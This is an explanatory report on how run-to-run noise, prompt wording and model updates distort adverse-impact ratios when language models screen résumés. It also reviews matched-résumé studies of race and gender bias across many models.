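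Researchers can easily misjudge which prompt edits are harmless. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with several versions of the prompt. Four versions gave similar accuracy, between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded it because every version had to keep the same answer format. Scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have made the prompt look like the main source of variation. A résumé screener that treats an unreadable reply as a low score would have the same problem, and would lower applicants' scores for reasons unrelated to their résumés.

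The main objection to treating the configuration as the procedure is that many employers can neither see nor freeze it. A vendor may keep its prompt secret, and providers update proprietary models without notice. Even the vendor can't control some settings. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found that the models they tested accepted only the default temperature when reasoning was switched on. Treating every edit as a new procedure also leaves fewer applicants for each one, so a vendor that changes its prompt every month might never accumulate enough data for a significant result.

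These serious practical problems limit what an employer can find out, but an update can change who passes even if nobody notices it. An employer can at least record the date and any version identifier for each decision, and require its vendor to announce changes. It can also combine evidence across versions with the Mantel-Haenszel test, using versions in place of jobs, so that short-lived versions still contribute to the total. If it cannot separate the versions, the yearly ratio still describes what happened to applicants, but it is a poor guide to what the current version will do.

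Freezing the configuration would not make every decision repeatable either. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to judge which of two answers was better for each of 500 prompts, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. Rerunning the same setup changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100.

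### How run-to-run variation changes the ratio

A simple model shows what this kind of variation does to an impact ratio. Suppose each score is a sum of three parts:

score = group mean + candidate difference + run noise

The candidate differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The run noise also follows a bell curve, with SD s, and is independent for every candidate and every run. The two group means are 0.3 apart, and the cutoff is at the higher group's mean. Within each group, the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from differences between candidates, is

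ICC = 1 / (1 + s²)

Half of the higher-scoring group passes, however much noise there is. The lower-scoring group has to clear a cutoff 0.3 above its own mean, and its scores have a total SD of √(1 + s²). If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

lower group's selection rate = Φ(−0.3 / √(1 + s²)) = Φ(−0.3 √ICC)

The impact ratio is this rate divided by 0.5. The table also gives the chance that a candidate from the higher-scoring group passes on one run and fails on another, which is arccos(ICC)/π at this cutoff.

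| ICC | SD of run noise | Lower group's selection rate | Impact ratio | Result differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 0 | 38.2% | 0.764 | 0% |
| 0.987 | 0.11 | 38.3% | 0.766 | 5% |
| 0.942 | 0.25 | 38.5% | 0.771 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 41.6% | 0.832 | 33% |
| 0 (all noise) | – | 50% | 1 | 50% |

Independent noise moves the ratio toward 1 because it spreads out the scores, which makes the gap of 0.3 smaller relative to that spread. Noise would barely change the ratio at the high ICCs of 0.987 and 0.942 that Ul Haq and colleagues measured for two recent OpenAI models scoring résumés. In this example, the ICC would have to fall to about 0.71 before noise alone raised the ratio to 0.80.

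The last column is more troubling for applicants. At an ICC of 0.942, noise barely changes the impact ratio, yet about one candidate in nine would get a different result on a second run. An employer could repeat the screen and get nearly the same ratio while rejecting a noticeably different set of people.

The scorer at the bottom of the table is purely random. It ignores the résumé and passes half of each group, so its expected impact ratio is 1. With few applicants it might still fail the four-fifths rule by chance, but with enough of them it will pass. The Guidelines do not require an employer to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact, so an employer could also use a random scorer without validating it. The scorer would be useless to the employer and arbitrary for applicants, but adverse impact analysis is not designed to detect either fault.

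Industrial psychologists sometimes combine selection measures to reduce adverse impact. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, considered a test with a group gap of 1 SD. Adding an uncorrelated measure of equal weight with no group gap reduces the gap in the combined score to 0.71 SD. The effect on the adverse impact ratio would be the same whether the added measure predicted job performance well or was a random number. An employer therefore needs separate evidence of validity before it treats a higher ratio as an improvement.

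Repeatable scores are not evidence of validity either. Laya, one of the models Ul Haq and colleagues tested, gave identical scores on every run but was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

How far noise pulls the ratio toward 1 depends partly on the cutoff. If the higher group's selection rate is 10%, the ratio is 0.57 without noise and 0.68 at an ICC of 0.5, so even heavy noise would not raise it to the passing threshold of 0.8. With a very lenient cutoff, 2 SDs below the higher group's mean, the same noise lowers the ratio slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96, because it adds failures in both groups, but more in the lower-scoring one.

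The model also assumes that noise is equally large for everyone. Suppose two groups have the same mean, but one has perfectly repeatable scores and the other has run noise with an SD of 0.5, perhaps because speech recognition handles its accent less reliably. With a cutoff 1 SD below the mean, 84% of the first group and 81% of the second would pass. With a cutoff 1 SD above the mean, 16% of the first group and 19% of the second would pass.

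### How a shift in everyone's scores changes the ratio

Rewording a prompt or updating a model can raise or lower every candidate's score. Averaging over many applicants does not remove this shift, because all the scores move in the same direction. Suppose the gap between groups is still 0.3, there is no run noise, and the cutoff is unchanged.

| Prompt | Higher group's selection rate | Lower group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
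|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every score by 1 SD | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |
| Original | 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| Raises every score by 1 SD | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |

The employer fails the four-fifths rule with the original prompt and passes it with the generous one, although the gap between the groups' scores is the same. Sackett and colleagues tabulated the adverse impact ratio for many gaps and selection rates. For a gap of 0.3 SD, the ratio rises from 0.57 when 10% of the higher-scoring group is selected to 0.93 when 90% is selected.

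A much smaller shift can be enough. In this example, raising every score by about a quarter of an SD lifts the ratio from 0.76 to 0.80. In Kishore's tutorial, the average simulated scores from four equivalent prompts range from 2.47 to 3.04 on a scale from 0 to 5, a spread of a little over half the SD of the differences between the texts. Kishore chose these values for illustration, so they do not show how far real prompts differ. Still, shifts of this size would often change the outcome of the four-fifths rule.

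The ratios in the table are correct, and a harsh prompt does leave the lower-scoring group with a smaller share of the places. But the generous prompt has a higher ratio only because it makes the screen easier to pass, not because it treats the two groups more equally. An employer can check this by adjusting the cutoff so that each prompt passes the same share of all applicants. If the ratios then agree, the prompts differed only in severity.

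A shared shift has no effect if the employer ranks everyone with the same configuration and invites the top 50. But if an update arrives halfway through the application period, candidates assessed by the version that gives higher scores take more of the places. This could cause a disparity between groups if one tends to apply earlier than the other.

Prompts and updates can also change the gap between groups' scores, for example by giving more weight to unbroken employment. The impact ratio could change because the gap widens, because the model scores more harshly, or both, so an employer needs the scores as well as the pass and fail totals to find the cause.

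### Three questions about group differences

"Does the screener have adverse impact?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the employer's actual decisions differed by group. The second is whether this configuration would, on average, select the groups at different rates if it scored similar applicants again. The third is whether the same would be true of other configurations the employer could reasonably have used.

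The impact ratio directly measures the disparity in actual decisions. If 51 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women passed, the selection rates differed, and rerunning the model cannot change what happened to the people who were rejected. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that courts use significance tests retrospectively, to assess whether a practice caused the disparity or chance could have produced it.

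An ordinary significance test assesses what the configuration would do on average, even if the scorer is noisy, provided that the employer scored each applicant once, used one configuration throughout, and made each decision independently. Random variation in the scorer's output is then one more reason a given applicant might pass or fail, and the usual formula already allows for it. The test becomes misleading if the data mix several versions or count the same applicant more than once.

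"In expectation" can refer to the applicants the employer has or to those it might get next. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, similarly separates an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is usually larger for the wider population, because another sample of questions could have been easier or harder. Likewise, an employer can learn a great deal about how its screener treats 200 particular applicants and still be quite unsure how it will treat the next 200.

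The ordinary test cannot show whether a result would hold under other configurations, because the data come from only one, and adding applicants does not help. Messing showed this with language models judging data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Messing took the average over three models and five prompts as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one model and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100. The larger sample narrowed the interval around the result for that one configuration, which differed from the average Messing wanted to estimate.

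A rejected applicant will mainly care about the decisions the employer made, but an employer choosing a prompt also needs to know about the alternatives. So might a plaintiff trying to show that a less harmful prompt was available. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers testing a model before use have information that nobody can recover afterward. Developers can, for example, run several prompts on the same applicants, whereas hiring records normally contain one result per person.

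Testing in advance also makes it easy to pick a flattering result. If an employer tries ten equivalent prompts whose measured ratios vary by chance around 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest ratio will be about 0.83 on average. Messing describes the same problem in AI benchmarks, where developers can submit many variants and publish only the highest score. Looking for a prompt with less adverse impact is still worthwhile, and the Guidelines encourage it, but the employer should test the chosen prompt again on different applicants before relying on its ratio.

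### A test design that answers all three

An employer can answer all three questions by scoring the same candidates repeatedly under several prompts. Psychologists call this a crossed design because every candidate is scored under every prompt. In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the model scores them from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores 60 or more passes.

The employer freezes the configuration and records the model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings, cutoff, and how its software extracts text and reads the model's replies. It also keeps the raw replies and counts those the software could not read. If it cannot get some of these details from the vendor, it records the dates of scoring and treats any announced update as a new version.

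In the live screen, 51 men and 40 women passed. The impact ratio is 0.78 (95% interval 0.58 to 1.07), which fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.6).

**The employer scores each candidate several times under several prompts.** It chooses the prompts before seeing any results and keeps the rubric's content the same in all of them. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. An employer with a very large applicant pool can use a representative sample. Here, the employer uses its live prompt, A, and two rewordings, B and C, and runs each one five times on every candidate. This gives 15 scores per person and 3,000 in total.

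When auditing a live screen that uses only one score per applicant, the employer should apply the cutoff to each repeated score separately, not to their average. Averaging would remove much of the noise that real applicants face. In the earlier model with an ICC of 0.5, a single score gives an impact ratio of 0.83, but the average of five gives 0.78. An audit based on averages would therefore report a failure for a screen that passes the four-fifths rule in practice. For the same reason, an employer that starts averaging scores to make its decisions less arbitrary may lower its impact ratio.

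| Prompt | Men's average score | Women's average score | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 60 | 57 | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 193 of 500 (38.6%) | 0.77 |
| B | 55 | 52 | 157 of 500 (31.4%) | 109 of 500 (21.8%) | 0.69 |
| C | 65 | 62 | 343 of 500 (68.6%) | 288 of 500 (57.6%) | 0.84 |

The totals of 500 are decisions, not people.

**Split the variance.** The employer can use standard statistical software to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Suppose the variance is 100 between candidates within a group, 25 between prompts and 6 between reruns. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the prompts do not change the order of the candidates, though real ones usually would. Kishore's tutorial uses two measures of repeatability, which for a single prompt come down to

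repeatability for ranking = C / (C + I + R)

repeatability for a cutoff = C / (C + I + P + R)

where C is the variance between candidates, P the variance between prompts, R the variance between reruns, and I the variance that arises when prompts reorder candidates. Here the results are 100/106 = 0.94 for ranking and 100/131 = 0.76 for a cutoff. The prompts differ in severity, which affects who clears the cutoff but not who ranks highest.

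Rerunning only one configuration would miss this. In Kishore's simulated data, covering three models and four prompts, repeated runs of one configuration had a reliability of about 0.93. Repeatability for ranking fell to 0.74 once Kishore counted differences between prompts and models as error. Scoring each text five times with the same configuration raised it only to 0.78, whereas four scores spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

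The largest source of variance differs between tasks. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for under 0.5%. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot to find the largest sources before paying for a full test. In that benchmark, using three prompts and three judges without reruns cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination repeatedly cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by a further 5%.

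Three prompts are enough to show the arithmetic but not to estimate the variance between prompts precisely. With four prompts, Kishore's 95% interval for that variance ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore suggests using six to ten, which is practical because extra wordings take little effort to write.

The employer should resample by candidate. Under prompt A, the model passed men in 50.0% of decisions and women in 38.6%. If the employer entered these as 500 men and 500 women, the z-test would give 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0003. But there are only 100 people in each group, each scored five times. The repeated scores show more about how the model scores those people, and almost nothing about how it would score other applicants.

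*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this error pseudoreplication: treating repeated responses as if they came from independent participants. The size of the error depends on how similar the repeated results are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

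where n is the number of results per person and ρ is the correlation between two results for the same person. In the example, ρ is about 0.78 for pass-or-fail results, so the design effect is 1 + 0.78 × 4 = 4.1. The 500 decisions are worth about 500/4.1 = 122 applicants scored once. Dividing z by the square root of 4.1 reduces it from 3.6 to 1.8, and the p-value becomes 0.07.

The employer can make the correction by resampling, also called bootstrapping. A computer draws 100 men and 100 women at random from the original applicants, allowing repeats, and takes all 15 results for each person it draws. It calculates the impact ratio for each prompt, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios for each prompt gives that prompt's interval. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that each person's results must stay together because drawing them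 singly would treat related observations as independent and make the interval too narrow.

For prompt A, the corrected interval is about 0.58 to 1.03, compared with 0.67 to 0.89 if the employer wrongly counts 500 people per group. The corrected interval is barely narrower than the one from the single live run, so further reruns would add little. The employer needs more applicants to settle whether this configuration would treat future men and women differently. The answer is much clearer for these 200 people, because the difference of 11.4 percentage points is uncertain by only about 3 points if chance comes only from the reruns, compared with about 12.5 points for future applicants.

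When a test compares several groups, the noise floor, which is the spread expected from reruns alone, must come from as many reruns as there are groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, scored identical profiles under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the range of the six scores, from lowest to highest, with the difference between two reruns. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. They later showed that six random scores would produce a ratio of about 2.25 with no group effect, because the range of six numbers tends to be wider than the range of two.

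Impact ratios have the same problem, since they compare each group with the one selected most often. If everyone in six groups of 100 people has a 50% chance of passing, the highest and lowest selection rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, which corresponds to an impact ratio of roughly 0.78 for the lowest group. With two groups, the average difference would be under six points.

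**Results should be reported separately for each prompt and version.** The impact ratios for the three prompts range from 0.69 to 0.84, so whether the screen passes the four-fifths rule depends on wording that was supposed to make no difference. A single average would hide this. Women average 3 points less than men under every prompt, however. The prompts therefore differ in severity, and the employer cannot remove the gap in scores by choosing prompt C.

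The employer should also check how many individual results change when it switches prompts, and compare this with how many change when it reruns the same prompt. Yorke made this comparison after telling the judge to put accuracy first, and found that 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. But rerunning each setup with the same instructions changed about 20% of outcomes on average, so the new instructions accounted for only 6.7 percentage points of the difference.

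**Employers should retest after every update.** Suppose the vendor then releases a new version. The employer runs prompt A on the same 200 candidates, five times each, and gets these results.

| Version | Men's average score | Women's average score | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 57 | 50.0% | 38.6% | 0.77 |
| New | 70 | 65.5 | 83.4% | 70.4% | 0.84 |

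The gap in average scores has grown from 3 points to 4.5 with the update, but the impact ratio has risen because the new version gives everyone higher scores. An employer that looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that the update had solved the problem. If the employer raises its cutoff so that about half of the men pass again, the women's selection rate will fall to about 33% and the ratio to about 0.66.

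Scoring the same candidates with both versions makes the change in the gap much easier to detect. Suppose individual changes in score vary around each group's average change with an SD of 5 points. The standard error of the 1.5-point increase is then 5 × √(2/100), or 0.7 points, so the increase is just statistically significant. If the employer had compared the old version's applicants with 200 new ones, differences between the two sets of people would have raised the standard error to about 2 points, and the increase would not have been significant.

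## Experiments with matched résumés that differ only in the candidate's name or group

Researchers seldom have access to an employer's applicant records, so many test language-model screeners with matched-résumé experiments. They put different names on the same résumé and compare the model's scores or decisions. Everything else stays fixed, so a consistent difference must come from the name. An impact ratio from such an experiment has the same form as the ratio in the Uniform Guidelines, but it measures how a model responds to a signal of race or gender rather than how real groups of applicants fare.

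### From mailed applications to prompts

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the design famous in 2004. They answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under distinctively white names and some under distinctively black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which adapts the method for language models, reports that the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The callback rate was 6.5% for black names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for white names, which makes the impact ratio about 0.67. Stronger résumés substantially helped applicants with white names but did little for those with black names (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*).

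An employer would notice if the same résumé arrived twice under different names, but a language model handles each request separately, so researchers can send it the same résumé under different names thousands of times. They ask the model either to score one résumé at a time or to rank several at once. In a ranking, a candidate's place also depends on the other résumés and sometimes on their order, so careful researchers shuffle them.

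Gao and colleagues used the one-at-a-time method with 24,024 pairs of profiles. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the black name in 443. In the other pairs, both candidates got the same decision. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions. If names made no difference, those pairs should divide about evenly, and

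z = (953 − 443) / √(953 + 443) = 13.6

The ordinary two-proportion test would give a z of about 8, because it ignores the pairing. Matching therefore makes small effects easier to detect.

### The experiments of 2024

In 2024 Bloomberg asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs at Fortune 500 companies. The names suggested men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. The journalists assigned names at random, shuffled the résumés, and repeated the ranking about 1,000 times per job. They counted how often each group came first and applied the four-fifths rule. For a software engineering job, Black women's names came first in 11% of rankings. This was 36% less often than the group that came first most often, which gives an impact ratio of 0.64.

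Lerner objected in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* that Bloomberg had not tested for statistical significance. With eight groups, even a ranker that chose at random would usually fail the four-fifths rule. In 1,000 random rankings, the lowest number of first places for any group would typically be about 109 and the highest about 141, a ratio of 0.77.

Lerner found significant differences for GPT-3.5 in two of the four jobs, financial analyst and HR specialist, and none for GPT-4. These results do not justify the article's headline claim that ChatGPT "isn't racist", since GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in half the jobs and 1,000 rankings could be too few to detect a modest effect. The two accounts also conflict on software engineering. Lerner reports p-values of 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for GPT-4, but a spread from 11% to 17% in 1,000 rankings would give a p-value below 0.01.

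*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which convert a document into a list of numbers. Software can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description, without prompting the model for an opinion of the candidate. The study used 120 names, chosen so that differences in name frequency would not distort the results.

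*AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (University of Washington, 2024) reports that white-associated names did significantly better in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%, and that the models never favored black men's names over white men's. A later account, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), describes 27 tests covering three models and nine occupations. Because the percentages count tests rather than applicants, a system that favored white names by a tiny but statistically significant margin in every test would score 100% and could still pass the four-fifths rule.

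Johann Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same year. They had 11 chatbot-style models assess applicants for teaching jobs from materials that included interview transcripts, and the models rated women and people of color more favorably, according to Knowledge at Wharton. JobFair, a benchmark from the same period, used real anonymized résumés. Seven of the ten models it tested were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, according to a review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

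### Larger samples and newer models

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each candidate's work history, education and skills at random and then assigned a random name, so the groups were equally qualified on average, though they did not match résumés in pairs.

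On average, black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, and black men scored 0.30 points lower. The scores cluster on multiples of five, so an average drop of 0.30 could mean that about six résumés in 100 dropped by five points. About 35% of résumés reached a cutoff of 80. At that cutoff, black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely, and black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely.

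If 35% of white men pass, then 33.6% of black men and 36.7% of black women pass, and the impact ratio between black men and black women is about 0.92. If the four groups are equally large, about 35.2% of all black candidates and 35.7% of all white candidates pass, a ratio of 0.98. The comparison by race that the Guidelines require therefore shows almost none of the penalty on black men.

The team later repeated the experiment with four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave black men lower ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes David Rozado's comparison of 22 models across 70 professions, which also found a preference for women in nearly all of them.

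Gao and colleagues covered the widest range of release dates, with 14 models from May 2023 to April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone screen. This table gives the results by race for six of the models, with impact ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Candidates advanced | White rate minus black rate (points) | Pairs where only the white name passed | Pairs where only the black name passed | Impact ratio | Lower group |
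|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 0.98 | Black |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 0.99 | White |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 0.93 | White |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.99 | White (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 1.00 | White (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 0.98 | White |

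GPT-3.5 was the only model to favor white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored black names and four showed no clear difference. Seven of those nine results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. In the gender comparison, GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favored women and two showed no difference.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then moved models toward neutrality. The evidence for the reversal is weak because only one model dates from 2023. OpenAI's models fit the move toward neutrality, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, does not. The main race comparison also pools men and women, so an advantage for black women could offset a penalty for black men like the one An and colleagues found.

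Almost all of these differences are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, for a ratio of 0.79. Its gap of 5.8 points was enough to fail because it advanced only a quarter of candidates. A given gap lowers the ratio more when fewer candidates advance, so comparing GPT-3.5 with human employers in percentage points is misleading. GPT-3.5's racial gap was about two-thirds as large as the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, but its impact ratio was 0.98 and theirs was 0.67.

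An average near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions on the two résumés in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. About 45% of the candidates it advanced under one name did not advance under the other, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each decision as repeatable, so their results cannot show how many decisions would have changed on a second run with the same name.

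### How the task and the prompt change the direction

GPT-3.5 favored women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, but it favored men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The résumés and instructions also differed, and the teams may have used different releases of the model. Whatever the cause, an employer could not safely assume that GPT-3.5 would favor women in its own screening.

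Which group a model favors can also depend on what it is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men when prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, although it had advanced women more often in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

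However, the researchers also added words such as "decisive" to the male versions and "empathetic" to the female versions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they tested this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

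Instructions to ignore race and gender work less reliably than simple experiments suggest. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on real information-technology résumés. With a plain prompt, racial gaps nearly disappeared. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

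Asking those three commercial systems to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Whenever adding context produced a bias, it favored black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, an obvious possible cause, made little difference.

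A gap of 11 percentage points in pass rates fails the four-fifths rule if the favored group passes at 30%, where the impact ratio is 0.63, but not if it passes at 80%, where the ratio is 0.86.

The models' explanations did not help identify the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the group signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Editing a model's internal calculations worked better. They located the patterns of numbers that distinguished the groups and set them to a midpoint, which kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test. An employer that rents a closed model through a vendor cannot normally do this.

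Ranking can reveal preferences that hardly affect individual scores, because it forces a model to separate candidates it would otherwise score alike. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with both scoring and ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores for five racial groups ranged only from 4.29 to 4.36. When it ranked batches containing one résumé from each group, the white candidate's average place was 2.0 and the Native American candidate's was 3.7. In pairs of one man and one woman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first about 89% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini put the woman first about 75% of the time. But each batch combined different original résumés, so differences in quality may have contributed to these gaps.

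The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models rate candidates from different groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models whose weights anyone can download, and stated each candidate's group outright instead of implying it with a name. The models recommended women less strongly for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "dominant", and cooperative wording partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. Newer models usually show differences in the opposite direction, but this study asked the models to judge how well a job suited a candidate, which is slightly different from screening applicants.

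Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, looked for differences in how a model weighs each qualification. They combined 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairings on a 10-point scale. Too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points. Compared with a European man's name, a European woman's name added 0.002 points on average and an Arab man's name added 0.001, but neither difference was significant.

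Those averages hide small differences that cancel out. Among candidates who matched the project perfectly, men with Arab names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names. But the model penalized a lack of experience 0.071 points less if the name was Arab, which more than offset that gap. A strict cutoff could therefore slightly disadvantage men with Arab names, while a lenient one could slightly favor them. These effects are tiny compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3 points, though the model relied more on demographic signals when it ranked candidates side by side.

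### Why the ratio is not a finding of adverse impact

The Guidelines base the impact ratio on people who applied for a job. In a matched-résumé experiment, the researchers choose the résumés, and their choice can determine the ratio. Suppose a woman's name lowers a résumé's score by one point and the cutoff is 60. If every résumé would score 60 under a man's name, all the men pass, none of the women do, and the ratio is zero. If every résumé would score 70 under a man's name, everyone passes and the ratio is 1, even though the model still takes one point off for a woman's name.

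The groups in these experiments have equal qualifications by design. This isolates the effect of the name, but it removes every disparity that comes from differences in education, work history or the way people describe themselves. Duke Power's diploma requirement, which was challenged in *Griggs*, caused a disparity of this kind, yet it would have passed a name-swap test because a diploma counted the same whoever held it.

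Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race or gender. If a model scores a distinctively black name lower, it may be responding partly to assumptions about class. The applicant still gets the lower score, but the result is harder to generalize to black applicants whose names carry different associations. Adding other signals of race can introduce similar problems. Karvonen and Marks compared graduates of Howard and Morehouse, historically black colleges, with graduates of Georgetown and Emory, and acknowledged that a college also conveys prestige and academic focus.

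Models may not detect some signals of a candidate's group at all. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the intended group from the full profile. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

Adverse impact analysis has the opposite strengths: it includes every difference between real applicants but cannot isolate the response to names.

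### An employer whose two tests disagree

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company whose screening model gives a lot of weight to unbroken employment. The model also slightly favors women's names, as many newer models do.

| Employment history | Men applying | Women applying | Pass rate under a man's name | Pass rate under a woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 800 | 400 | 60% | 62% |
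| With a gap | 200 | 600 | 20% | 22% |

In the live screen, 520 men and 380 women pass. The impact ratio is 0.38/0.52 = 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. The difference is also far too large to attribute to chance (z = 6.3).

The company then runs a matched-résumé experiment on the same 2,000 résumés, giving each one a man's name and then a woman's. The model passes 880 résumés with men's names (44%) and 920 with women's names (46%). The ratio is 0.96, and men have the lower rate. A vendor could truthfully report that its model slightly favors women while the employer's records show substantial adverse impact against women.

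Both results are correct. If the women had applied under men's names, 360 of them (36%) would have passed. Differences in employment history therefore put women 16 points behind men, but having women's names raises their pass rate by 2 points, leaving a gap of 14.

Removing names could make the adverse impact worse. If the model then treated everyone as it now treats men, the impact ratio would fall to 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. But it might not treat nameless résumés that way, since *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored named résumés higher than nameless ones and others scored them lower. The company would have to either reconsider the weight it gives to unbroken employment, to reduce the main disparity, or show that the job requires unbroken employment.

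The two tests can also disagree the other way, if stronger records among the women who apply offset a penalty on their names.

### Checking one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to join the two approaches by applying the swap to each decision a system has made. The audit scores an applicant, replaces protected characteristics and close stand-ins for them with a common baseline meant to represent the advantaged group, and scores the applicant again:

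shift = original score − score after the replacement

The audit flags a decision if the replacement moves the applicant across the cutoff. The average shift within each group then shows how much of the score gap comes from the protected characteristics. In the example above, rescoring the women as men would reduce the number who pass from 380 to 360. This rescoring would identify the effect of the names but leave the 16-point gap from employment history unchanged.

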